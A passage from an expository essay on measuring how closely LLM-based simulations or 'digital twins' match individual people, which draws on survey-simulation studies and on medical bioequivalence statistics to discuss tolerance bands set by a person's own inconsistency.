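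Someone's answers in one round may share a mood, or an opinion that the person later dropped, so some of them can help predict the rest. This is more likely than the second-round answers being harder to predict, because then the demographic simulation should have lost more accuracy too. An emulation of the researcher might also benefit from a shared mood or passing opinion if the investigator trained and tested it on scores from the same afternoon.

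The self-agreement figure may be too high. On 108 of the 131 questions the two studies share, participants were more consistent over these two weeks than people in the GSS's own repeat surveys were over two years. Real changes of opinion over two years could explain the difference, but so could participants remembering their earlier answers. If memory raised their self-agreement, the true ceiling is lower than the one calculated here.

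### Matching the answers but not the pattern

A simulation can predict individuals' answers well and still misrepresent how answers are distributed across the group. Suppose a question divides people 70 to 30, and nothing in their interviews indicates who is on which side. The best guess for each person is the majority answer. A simulation that always gives that answer will be right 70% of the time, but the simulated people will be unanimous.

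Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulations.

| Measure | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interviews and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a question's average answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance from the real distribution of answers (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
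| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the money-maximising choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The simulated people vary too little, and their opinions correlate too strongly. For example, views on guns predict views on school prayer better in the simulation than in real life. Adding interviews and surveys typically closed about half of the gap between simulated and real people, and fine-tuning closed about 69%, but neither reduced the simulated people's tendency to make money-maximising choices.

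The second row shows compressed variance, meaning the simulated answers are less spread out than the real ones. Some compression is unavoidable in a steady system. The researcher's single scores have a standard deviation of about 2.24, but her stable judgments have a standard deviation of 2, so a system that reproduced her stable judgments perfectly would have 89% of the spread in her scores.

For the GSS questions with ordered answers, the same calculation gives about 87%, which happens to be what Park and colleagues measured. This match doesn't mean the simulation is nearly perfect. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.64 with the answers produce the smallest squared errors when they have only 64% of the answers' spread. The simulation's answers therefore vary more than its accuracy justifies, and some of that variation must be in the wrong places.

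Noise also weakens the correlations between real answers, so a simulation that answers consistently should show somewhat stronger correlations. With a retest correlation of 0.76 for each question, removing the noise would raise the average correlation from 0.12 to about 0.16. The combined simulation's average is 0.21, so noise can explain only part of the excess.

The economic games are an extreme case. The fine-tuned model achieved the smallest average error of any system tested by predicting the same answer for nearly every participant. Its error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the combined simulation and 0.21 for the participants' own retest.

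An emulation of a single researcher could fail in the same way. If it scored nearly every proposal between 4 and 6, its average error might be small, but it would be useless for choosing projects because it would never pick out the few proposals she would give a 9.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built simulations that they call digital twins. They asked 2,058 US adults roughly 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then used most of each person's answers to predict the rest, which came from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of buying decisions. The participants repeated these tasks about two to four weeks later.

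The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, about 88% of the participants' retest accuracy of 81.72%. But the scoring gives partial credit, so a prediction that misses by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 still scores 83%. Random guessing scores 59.17% overall, which is 72% of the retest accuracy. The twins closed a little over half of the gap between random guessing and retest accuracy.

Here too, a predictor could be more accurate than the retest figure. When people answer on a scale and their noise follows a bell curve, a predictor that always gives a person's average answer has an average error about 71% as large as the average difference between that person's two answers. The participants' two answers differed by an average of 18% of the scale, so the best possible accuracy would be about 87% if all the questions used a scale and had this kind of noise.

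Some of the twins' mistakes were systematic. One task offered a vaccine against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, but the vaccine kills 5%. About 45% of the participants refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. In another task, participants saw a high or low number and then estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number they saw influenced their estimates, while 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer.

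Many of the same investigators then ran a larger test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. They compared the twins with the same model given less information.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
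|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of a person's own answers barely improved accuracy over demographics alone, but it did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is one point off each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it correctly shows that the second person feels less in control.

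Occasion noise can't explain why the correlations are so low. Even if people's retest correlation on these tasks were only 0.25, a perfect predictor could reach 0.50.

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations for personality, 0.86 for the combined simulation and 0.95 for the participants' retest, but they calculated these across each person's five traits. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that reproduces this pattern will score well even with little information about the individual. Even the demographic simulation scored 0.73. When the researchers compared different people on the same trait, as Peng and colleagues do, the correlation was 0.56 for the interview simulation and 0.86 for the retest. In the economic games, the same comparison gives 0.11 for the interview simulation, far below the ceiling of 0.66 implied by the participants'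 retest correlation of 0.44.

The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the reverse on the GSS, where their combined simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The two projects used different models and inputs, but the questions may also have contributed to the different results. Predicting one survey attitude from many others is probably easier than predicting how someone will behave in an unfamiliar task.

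Newer models improved results in one project but not in the other. On the same 150 GSS questions, the interview simulations scored 65.6% with GPT-4o and 69.4% with Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several other models on the *Twin-2K-500* tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. In a separate test on personality questions, Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to match the distribution of people's real answers. This weakened the correlations with individual people's answers. Adding random variation to make simulated answers look more lifelike has the same drawback as copying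 the researcher's noise.

A recurring problem is that simulations answer more questions correctly than the people they represent. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated older people in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a survey on ageing and retirement. Simulations built only from demographics gave too many correct answers to finance questions and too few "don't know" responses. Using about 175 of each person's survey answers made the simulations more realistic, but they still made fewer mistakes than the real people.

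### From survey answers to expert work

The people in these studies were members of the public, and most of the questions took them seconds to answer. A researcher scoring a research proposal, by contrast, has to read it, find its weak points and decide how much they matter. Her score depends on details that no earlier question could have covered.

The economic games are probably the closest Park and colleagues came to decisions with consequences, and the interviews and surveys didn't help predict what people chose in them. The transcripts gave the model a basis for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5% of cases. A researcher's old emails might be equally uninformative about her view of a new method.

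But she may have left much better evidence than a life story. The surveys predicted GSS attitudes better than the interviews did, perhaps because their questions were more like the ones the model had to answer. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of answers closely related to personality predicted it nearly as well as everything the person had said. So 50 scored proposals with her comments might be more useful than hours of conversation about her career. More of the same material may add little, since Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview and lost only about two points of accuracy.

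A simulation's superior knowledge also has a different meaning in expert work. If a model marks a proposal down for a flaw in a proof that the researcher would have missed, all of these accuracy measures would count the mismatch with her score as an error, just as they do when a twin knows how many African countries belong to the United Nations and the person does not.

Experts' consistency varies so much from task to task that self-agreement of 79.5% on a social survey is a poor guide to how consistently the researcher scores proposals, so the survey figures can't replace her own retest. The baseline would also change, from the sample's most common answer on the GSS to the average score her colleagues give the same proposal. An emulation that can't predict her scores better than that average may model the field well, but there would be little evidence that it captures anything specific to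 her.

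## How to turn within-person spread into a tolerance band

Accuracy figures show how far a simulation is from the person, but its users still have to decide how large a difference to accept. The same decision comes up in medicine when a hospital considers replacing an expensive test with a cheap one, or when a company wants to sell a generic drug. Medical statisticians have worked out ways to base the limit on how much the results of the original test or drug vary when the same person takes it more than once.

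### The repeatability coefficient

The simplest method comes from the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman. Their repeatability coefficient is the distance within which 95% of a person's repeat differences fall. These differences have a standard deviation √2 times the within-person one, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × within-person standard deviation ≈ 2.77 × within-person standard deviation

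The researcher's occasion noise is 1 point, so 95% of her second scores will be within 2.77 points of her first. *Clinical measurement and agreement* uses 2 instead of 1.96, which gives 2.83 points. It calls this the smallest real difference because a smaller difference is poor evidence that the true value has changed.

This suggests a simple but lenient rule, which is to accept an emulation if 95% of its scores are within 2.77 points of hers. A band that extends 2.77 points in both directions covers more than half of a scale from 0 to 10. A steady system can also stay inside the band more easily than she can. A system that scored every proposal 1.1 points below her stable judgment would still be within 2.77 points of her score 95% of the time.

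The tolerance band also depends on which expert's consistency is used to set it. In *Reproducibility and repeatability of 18F-(2S, 4R)-4-fluoroglutamine PET imaging in preclinical oncology models*, three analysts took repeated measurements from scans, and their repeatability coefficients were 0.16, 0.35 and 0.49. Between analysts 1 and 3, 95% of the differences lay within 0.47 of the average difference. That is about three times analyst 1's coefficient but slightly less than analyst 3's. The same disagreement could therefore be acceptable when emulating analyst 3 but too large when emulating analyst 1.

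### Individual equivalence

Individual equivalence makes this comparison directly. It comes from drug testing, where regulators usually approve a generic if the average amount of drug that reaches the blood is close enough to the original's. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must usually lie between 80% and 125%.

Equal averages can hide large differences in individual patients. If half of them absorb much more from the generic than from the original and half absorb much less, the averages will match, but a patient who switches partway through treatment may get the wrong dose. *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), therefore describes another approach, which compares the difference between the generic and the original in one patient with the difference between two doses of the original in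 that patient.

In *Assessing Individual Agreement*, Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber extended the approach to measuring instruments and human observers, with observers in place of drugs and cases in place of patients. Here, the researcher corresponds to the original drug, the emulation to the generic, and each proposal to a patient.

The average squared difference between the emulation's score and hers has four parts:

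- m², the square of the mean shift, where m is how much higher or lower the emulation scores on average
- D, the variance of the case-by-case differences between the emulation's stable judgments and hers, once the mean shift is removed
- v, the emulation's own variance when it scores the same proposal repeatedly
- w, her variance when she does the same

Two of her own scores for a proposal have an average squared difference of 2w. Subtracting this from m² + D + v + w and dividing by w gives

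individual equivalence score = (m² + D + v − w) / w

The score is the sum of the squared mean shift, the variance of the case-by-case differences, and the emulation's own variance, minus the original's variance, all divided by the original's variance. A score of 0 means the emulation differs from her by as much as she differs from herself, and higher scores are worse.

Barnhart and colleagues also express the result as a coefficient of individual agreement, which divides her average squared difference from herself by the emulation's from her:

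coefficient of individual agreement = 2w / (m² + D + v + w) = 2 / (score + 2)

A score of 0 gives a coefficient of 1, and the coefficient falls towards 0 as the emulation gets worse.

The coefficient of individual agreement was designed so that large differences between cases would not be enough to make it high. For example, investigators had measured the knee angles of 29 people with a manual instrument and an electronic one. On a standard correlation measure, agreement between the instruments was 0.96, mostly because the knees varied so much. The coefficient of individual agreement was only 0.25 when the manual instrument was the original, because its repeated readings were much closer to each other than to the electronic ones.

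### Where the regulator drew the line

Under the FDA's rule, a generic could score at most 2.49, which corresponds to a coefficient of individual agreement of at least 0.445. The limit comes from

((ln 1.25)² + 0.05) / 0.2² = 2.49

The first term is the usual 25% limit on the difference between averages, expressed in logarithms. The 0.05 is the sum of two allowances, 0.03 for differences that vary from patient to patient and 0.02 for extra variability in the generic. The 0.2 is a standard value for a drug's within-person standard deviation, also in logarithms.

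This limit is fairly generous. By the FDA's figures, if patient-to-patient differences were as large as the allowance, about a fifth of patients would fall outside the range of 80% to 125%, even if the overall averages were equal. A substitute exactly at the limit has a root-mean-square difference from the original that is 1.5 times the original's difference from itself. For the researcher, that would be 2.12 points, compared with her own 1.41.

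The FDA chose these numbers for drug concentrations, so there is no particular reason to use them for judgments about research. Barnhart and colleagues think the limit may be too strict for some measurements, and suggest that a score of 3 might be reasonable for blood pressure. But their slides on the same method also give a much stricter option, a coefficient of at least 0.8, which requires a score of 0.5 or less. The formula only measures the difference between a substitute and an original, so whoever uses it has to choose the limit.

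The rule never became established in drug regulation. *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000), an industry response to an earlier draft, reported that a detailed literature review had found no clinical evidence to justify the extra burden. According to BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence*, critics called the rule a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem, and the FDA returned to comparing averages. The FDA's 2022 draft revision of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* states that regulators do not currently use the individual approach. The final version replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026.

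Regulators kept the idea of scaling the band to the original's variability, but only for certain drugs. *Comparative Bioequivalence and Safety Evaluation of Ibuprofen/Phenylephrine Hydrochloride Fixed‐Dose Combination Tablets* gives an example for a highly variable drug. If the original's within-person standard deviation was at least 0.294 on the log scale, the investigators used a scaled band and also required the ratio of the averages to be between 80% and 125%. Otherwise they used the ordinary test.

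The lack of evidence that patients were being harmed is no reason to reject individual equivalence for emulations. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review of drugs for which small differences in dose matter, makes the more relevant criticism that the criterion adds everything into one number, so a difference in averages and a difference in variability can offset each other.

### Three substitutes for the researcher

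This offsetting can be serious, as the researcher's scores show. Her own variance is 1, and her stable judgments of the proposals have a standard deviation of 2. The table compares three possible substitutes for her and includes three simple systems to help interpret the scores.

| Substitute | m² | D | v | Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close emulation | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
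| Steady emulation with different judgments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Colleague | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| Perfect copy, noise included | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Her stable judgments, without noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.00 |
| System that always answers 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |

The close emulation marks proposals half a point too high or too low on average. Its stable judgments differ from hers by about another 0.8 points, and it has a little noise of its own. Its score is (0.25 + 0.64 + 0.25 − 1) / 1 = 0.14, so it differs from her only slightly more than she differs from herself.

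The steady emulation scores a seemingly perfect 0 because the credit it gets for having none of her noise exactly cancels the penalty for its different judgments. It always gives the same answer to a proposal, but that answer is typically a point away from her stable judgment. If these gaps follow a bell curve, about 16 of the 50 proposals will be more than a point off, and about two will be more than two points off. Scoring the proposals again will repeat the same errors.

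A perfect copy of the researcher also scores 0. If we averaged many scores for each proposal, the copy's averages would approach her stable judgments, but the steady emulation's would stay a point away.

Barnhart and colleagues expected the original to be at least as consistent as its substitute in most applications, as a standard medical test usually is. AI emulations, however, are likely to be more consistent than the people they emulate, and the simulations of survey participants were much more so. The credit for steadiness will therefore affect most emulations, and a low score is good evidence only when the investigator also reports D.

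The colleague is as noisy as the researcher, and her stable judgments are equally spread out and correlate at 0.75 with the researcher's. The variance of the case-by-case differences is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.75) × 2² = 2. Her scores also differ by half a point on average, so her result is (0.25 + 2 + 1 − 1) / 1 = 2.25. This is below the drug regulator's limit of 2.49, so she passes as the researcher.

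For some purposes this is the right result, since a funder may be equally happy with either of them. But an emulation of the researcher is supposed to capture what distinguishes her answers from other people's, and a test that her colleague can pass doesn't measure that.

A system that gives every proposal a 5, her average, fails by only a small margin. It would sit exactly at the looser limit that Barnhart and colleagues suggested for blood pressure, even though it cannot tell a brilliant proposal from a hopeless one. Barnhart and colleagues designed their coefficient so that a substitute would not score better just because the cases vary widely. As a result, the coefficient also doesn't test whether the substitute can tell the cases apart, so an investigator should report a correlation as well.

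### Small shifts that add up

The individual equivalence score can also hide a small, consistent shift. Suppose an emulation copies the researcher's judgments and her noise exactly, but marks every proposal half a point lower, which is half of her within-person standard deviation.

Nobody could detect the half-point shift on a single proposal, because the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Averaged over 50 proposals, the difference has a standard error of 1.41 / √50 = 0.2 points, so the shift is 2.5 standard errors from zero and hard to dismiss as chance. The emulation's individual equivalence score is still 0.25, well inside even the strict limit of 0.5.

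If the researcher recommends every proposal that she scores above 5, she will recommend about 25 of the 50, and the emulation will recommend about 21. An emulation that differed from her in no other way could score proposals as much as 1.58 points too low and still stay within the limit of 2.49. At 1.58 points too low, it would recommend only about 12.

Barnhart and colleagues analysed a real case of this kind, in which two human observers and a semi-automatic machine each took three blood pressure readings from 85 people. The machine's readings averaged 143.0 and the first observer's averaged 127.4, a difference of 15.6. Since the observer's repeatability coefficient was 17.0, a difference of that size in one patient could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between readings. But across all 85 people, the machine clearly read high. Its coefficient of individual agreement with the observer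 was 0.11, so in this case the low score did reveal the bias.

The FDA's rule guarded against such shifts by requiring the ratio of the averages to fall between 80% and 125%, whatever the overall score. An emulation needs a similar limit on its mean shift. How strict the limit should be depends on the job. A uniform shift does no harm if people use the scores only to rank proposals. Once they have measured the shift, they can also remove it by adding half a point to every score.

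Shifts that affect only some proposals are harder to find. If the emulation marks down only theoretical work, and ten of the 50 proposals are theoretical, a half-point shift on those ten is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. The shift will also change the ranking, and adding half a point to every score won't correct that. To find such a shift, an investigator would need to suspect it in advance and collect many more proposals of that kind.

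### Why noisier people get looser bands

Dividing by the original's variance gives an inconsistent person a more permissive band, so an emulation can be further from that person's stable judgments and still pass. With the limit at 2.49, a steady emulation of the researcher can typically be 1.87 points away from her stable judgments. If her noise had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1, the emulation could typically be 3.74 points away.

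The test would stop working even if she were less noisy than that. If her noise had a standard deviation of 1.07 points, the system that gives every proposal a 5 would pass. More generally, this system passes whenever the person's retest correlation is below about 0.78. If the software professionals' retest correlation of 0.7 held for each of them, a system that answered every task with a person's average estimate would count as equivalent to that person.

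Drug regulators accepted wider limits for highly variable drugs. Under the usual limits, such a drug can fail to show equivalence even to itself, because it can take 100 people or more to get a narrow enough confidence interval. *Bioequivalence* justifies the wider limits by pointing out that most of these drugs have a wide therapeutic index, meaning that they are safe and effective over a wide range of doses. An expert's inconsistency, however, doesn't show that the differences between their judgments are harmless. Pathologists were least consistent on borderline biopsies, where a different diagnosis could mean a different treatment.

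One answer is to scale the band to a fixed variance. The FDA did this for steady drugs to avoid needlessly narrow bands, dividing by the original's variance or by 0.2², whichever was larger. If the researcher's noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, for example, an emulation could differ from her stable judgments by at most about 0.19 points, which is far stricter than anyone choosing projects would need. The FDA's rule would prevent this, but it would still give noisy originals wider bands.

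To prevent that too, we could divide by the same fixed variance for everyone. Suppose that variance is 1, a researcher's noise has a variance of 4, and a steady emulation of her is typically 3 points away from her stable judgments. The emulation passes with a score of (9 − 4) / 4 = 1.25 if we divide by her own variance, but clearly fails with a score of (9 − 4) / 1 = 5 if we divide by the fixed one.

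However, the formula still subtracts her variance, so the same emulation would score 0 if her noise had a variance of 9. Barnhart and colleagues use a version that subtracts twice the fixed variance from the average squared difference. Her noise then raises the emulation's score rather than lowering it. With a variance of 4, even a perfect copy of her would score (4 + 4 − 2) / 1 = 6 and fail.

Barnhart and colleagues intended that version for originals whose variance is below the largest tolerable value. According to the slides on the method, investigators should also check whether a method's repeat error is acceptable before comparing it with anything else. The same check seems sensible for experts. If a researcher's scores for the same proposal often change by four points, it would be better to ask whether her single scores are worth imitating than to look for a band that fits them.

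Another solution is to leave her noise out of the limit and cap m² + D, the average squared distance between the emulation's stable judgments and hers. A cap of 1, for example, would let the emulation's stable judgments typically differ from hers by one point, however noisy she was. The close emulation would pass with 0.89, the steady emulation would be exactly at the limit, and the colleague would fail with 2.25.

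It also matters that these formulas use only the original's variance. If they used the average variance of the original and the emulation, a developer could improve the emulation's result by making it noisier. Barnhart and colleagues give a version that averages the variances, for comparisons in which neither side is the original. They tried both versions on three ways of measuring blockages in the neck arteries: a standard X-ray method and two newer, far less consistent scans. The coefficient for the right artery was 0.17 with the standard method as the original and 0.74 with no original, because the newer scans' own inconsistency widened the band.

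### How many repeats a test needs

The researcher has to score at least some proposals twice so that the investigator can estimate w. The investigator can calculate the overall score even if the emulation scores each proposal only once. But without repeat runs, the investigator can't separate D from v, and so can't tell the steady emulation from a perfect copy. Repeat runs take little effort, so there is little reason to skip them.

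Repeat runs also make shifts easier to detect. With one run of the emulation and one round of her scores, the half-point shift was 2.5 standard errors from zero. Averaging many runs increases that distance to 3.5 standard errors, and averaging two rounds of her scores as well increases it to 5.

A small test can easily be inconclusive. Barnhart and colleagues describe two radiologists who each measured arterial calcium twice on heart scans from 12 patients. Their coefficient of individual agreement was 0.75, which seems to pass comfortably, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.

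The FDA dealt with this uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A generic passed only if the upper 95% confidence bound for its score was below the limit. The agency required at least 12 people in any study, but its simulations suggested that for a drug with a within-person standard deviation of 0.30, a good generic would need 28 to 42 people, each taking both versions twice, to have an 80% chance of passing.

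The numbers for the researcher are similar. If she scores 30 proposals twice and the close emulation scores each once, the emulation has a little under an 80% chance of passing under the FDA's standard of proof. With 50 proposals, the chance is over 90%. Her colleague, whose true score is just below the limit, would need thousands of proposals to be likely to pass. So requiring proof keeps out most colleagues in practice, but only because the test is too small to show that they meet the limit.

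More proposals won't help if her repeat scores don't measure her noise properly. If she half-remembers her first scores, an investigator will estimate her variance at about 0.5 instead of 1, and the close emulation's score will rise from 0.14 to 2.28, which is almost a failure. If her views have changed enough to raise the estimate to 1.5, the score will fall to about −0.57. Neither change in the estimate affects the emulation or its differences from her single scores.

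### Would a colleague pass?

A useful check on any tolerance band is to give the test to the person's colleagues. If they pass, an emulation that passes may have learned only what everyone in the field knows.

This check needs a version of individual equivalence for experts who answer in categories. *Assessing observer agreement in studies involving replicated binary observations* (2007) provides one for yes-or-no answers by comparing the rate at which observers disagree with themselves to the rate at which they disagree with each other. For breast biopsies with atypia, pathologists disagreed with themselves 47% of the time and with each other 57% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.82, which would pass even the strict limit of 0.8.

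We can calculate the same ratio for every category of breast biopsy, skin biopsy and fingerprint decision in the earlier table of agreement rates. The lowest of the 13 ratios is 0.52, for the easier fingerprint exclusions, so a typical colleague would pass the 0.445 limit in every category. Some categories had more than two possible answers, and the rates depend on the cases the investigators chose, but the limit is still too loose to identify an individual pathologist or fingerprint examiner, even though it was too burdensome for drug companies.

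The specialists who looked for bleeding on brain scans are an exception. Their kappas were 0.86 with themselves and 0.40 with each other. If chance agreement was the same in both comparisons, they disagreed with themselves about a quarter as often as with their colleagues, so a colleague would fail the test. The test can therefore identify individuals when experts are consistent and differ from one another.

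Some researchers deliberately use the differences between people as the standard. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a computer model of the brain should pass if it differs from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another, in both behaviour and internal activity. An investigator measures the distances between every pair of people or animals, then the distances between the model and each of them, and checks whether the two sets of distances are similar.

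This standard is usually easier to meet than one based on a single individual's consistency. Feather and colleagues note that the similarity between brains is typically below the noise ceiling calculated from repeated measurements of the same participant. On some common tests of vision, models already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals. They have little room left to improve on those tests by that standard, though a model of one particular animal could still improve a lot.

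That is a reasonable goal for a model of brains in general, since no particular brain is the correct one, but it is the wrong goal for an emulation of one researcher. With the noise removed, her judgments correlate at 0.75 with her colleague's. An emulation that reached 0.75 would therefore meet the standard while matching her judgments no better than her colleague's do.

The two approaches also treat uncertainty differently. Feather and colleagues mainly require that a statistical test find no difference between the two sets of distances, and also that a summary such as the average distance not be systematically larger for the model. A small study may still miss a real difference and let a poor model pass, whereas under the FDA's rule a small study makes passing harder. Anyone who adapts the between-person standard for emulations would do better to use the FDA's burden of proof.

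Colleagues' scores are probably most useful as a minimum standard for the emulation to beat. The close emulation scores 0.14 on the researcher's proposals and her colleague scores 2.25, so the emulation has clearly learned something specific to her, whether or not 2.49 is the right limit. But the comparison doesn't help when colleagues' judgments are as close to each other's as to their own repeat judgments. The two human observers in the blood pressure study had an estimated coefficient of 1.0, so an emulation that matched one of them would match the other about equally well.

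## Whether an emulation should match a person more closely than they match themselves

Using the within-person spread as a tolerance band depends on an argument that people seldom spell out. For the researcher, it goes like this:

1. If she had scored a proposal on another day, she might have given a different score, and it would have been just as much hers.
2. If an emulation's scores differ from hers by no more than her own scores differ from each other, nobody has grounds to complain about the emulation.
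3. So there is no point in making it match her more closely.

The argument is appealing because nobody has to work out how much accuracy the job needs. Suppose an expert gives a proposal a 6 and her emulation gives it a 7. If she could easily have given it a 7 herself, it seems odd to call the emulation's score wrong.

### Answers the person would take back

She would not stand by some of the answers she gives on other days. She might score a proposal while ill, overlook the page that describes the control group, and give it a 3, but she would take the score back as soon as someone pointed out the page. If an emulation overlooks the same page, that is still an error, even though she might have made it too.

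In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people take back choices that conflict with their own principles. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, could adopt rules that would choose between lotteries for them, with real money at stake. Under one rule, Consistency, anyone who chose one lottery over another would always make the same choice between them. The rule appealed to 85% of participants, but 46% of those who adopted it then broke it in their own choices.

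The researchers showed participants each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged. In 79% of the 52 conflicts over Consistency, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. They left 13% of the conflicts unresolved and never simply dropped the rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and were more cautious. The original experiment had also offered deliberately unappealing rules, such as always switching to the other lottery next time, to check whether people change an answer just because an experimenter points out a conflict. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people corrected breaches of Consistency more readily than breaches of the switching rule. But hardly anyone had adopted the switching rule, and there were only seven breaches of it, so the comparison could easily have missed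 a real difference. Most people seem to want to be consistent, but it is unclear how often they regard a particular reversal as a mistake.

Fingerprint examiners have a stronger reason to take back an answer. If an examiner decides one time that two prints come from the same finger and another time that they don't, one of those answers must be wrong.

Moral philosophers also have to decide which of a person's judgments to count. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people start only from their "considered judgments", then adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, considered judgments exclude those people make when they are scared or upset, when they stand to gain from the answer, or when they have little confidence in it.

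Screening the researcher's scores in this way could make the tolerance band much narrower. Suppose she has an off day one time in ten, and her noise on those days has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For her overall variance to be 1, the variance on her good days must be about 0.42. The steady emulation whose stable judgments were typically a point away from hers had a seemingly perfect individual equivalence score of 0. Compared with her good days alone, it would score (1 − 0.42) / 0.42, or about 1.4, well outside the strict limit of 0.5.

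Screening can also discard judgments worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality but has little confidence in it. Excluding his unconfident judgments would remove the ones that might have led him to better principles. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that it is better to assess suspect judgments as part of the method than to ignore them from the start.

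A hesitant low score from the researcher might likewise be an early sign of a doubt she will later endorse. So an investigator could show her both scores with her comments and ask which one she stands by, instead of dropping every score from a bad day. Her reply would also be a noisy judgment, but asking her would at least catch slips like the overlooked page.

### Differences of the same size can do different harm

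Suppose an emulation of a fingerprint examiner matches 90% of her decisions, which is about how often examiners match their own earlier decisions. When real examiners changed a decision, they usually changed it to "inconclusive". If the emulation's mismatches were mostly false identifications, it would still match her about as often as she matches herself, but its errors could send innocent people to prison.

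Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. Suppose an emulation reproduces the researcher's stable judgments exactly for 49 proposals out of 50, but gives the other a 2 instead of a 9. The average squared distance from her stable judgments is 7² / 50 = 0.98. The emulation has no noise of its own, so its individual equivalence score is (0.98 − 1) / 1 = −0.02, slightly better than a perfect copy of her would get. But if her noise follows a bell curve, the chance that two of her own scores for the same proposal differ by 7 points or more is below one in a million.

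The test might not include any of the proposals on which the emulation fails. If one proposal in 50 triggers the failure, a random sample of 50 will miss it 36% of the time. If one in 500 does, the sample will miss it 90% of the time, and an investigator would need about 1,500 proposals to have a 95% chance of including one. The investigator would do better to look for such failures by trying unusual proposals, and to set a separate limit on the largest acceptable difference.

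*Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of research on how people combine facts into judgments, raises a related concern about correlations. Using them implicitly assumes that the harm from an error grows with its square and is the same whether the judgment is too high or too low. This may not be true of real decisions.

An emulation can also give similar answers for different reasons. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes an experiment in which people learned a complicated rule for judging objects by size, shape and colour. After training, one person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct values. A weighted sum fitted to those judgments correlated 0.89 with the correct values, although the correct rule was not a weighted sum. A formula can therefore give good answers without following either the person's reasoning or the true rule.

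This may not matter for scoring ordinary proposals. But suppose the researcher rewards careful work, while the emulation rewards long lists of control experiments, which careful applicants usually include. The two will agree until applicants discover that longer lists score higher and start padding theirs.

### Whether the band is at least a minimum

A defender of the band could reply that it was meant only as a necessary condition. An emulation outside the band fails, but one inside it must still pass other tests, including tests for rare failures and for the small, consistent shifts that individual equivalence can hide.

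This reply answers the counterexamples, but it no longer supports the conclusion that closer matching is pointless. If staying within the band is only one requirement among several, an emulation that meets it may still have a lot to improve. It may have learned no more about the researcher than a colleague whose judgments also fall within the band.

Staying within the band also probably isn't always necessary, because only some uses require an emulation that is indistinguishable from the researcher. If she is very consistent, the band can be narrower than the job requires. An emulation might also fall outside the band because it notices flaws that she consistently misses, which would make it a less faithful copy but possibly a better reviewer.

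### Formulas that outperform the experts they copy

An emulation that nobody has grounds to complain about could still be worth bringing closer to the researcher's stable judgments if those are more accurate than her single answers. The best evidence on this comes from judgmental bootstrapping, which means fitting a formula to an expert's judgments and using the formula in place of the expert.

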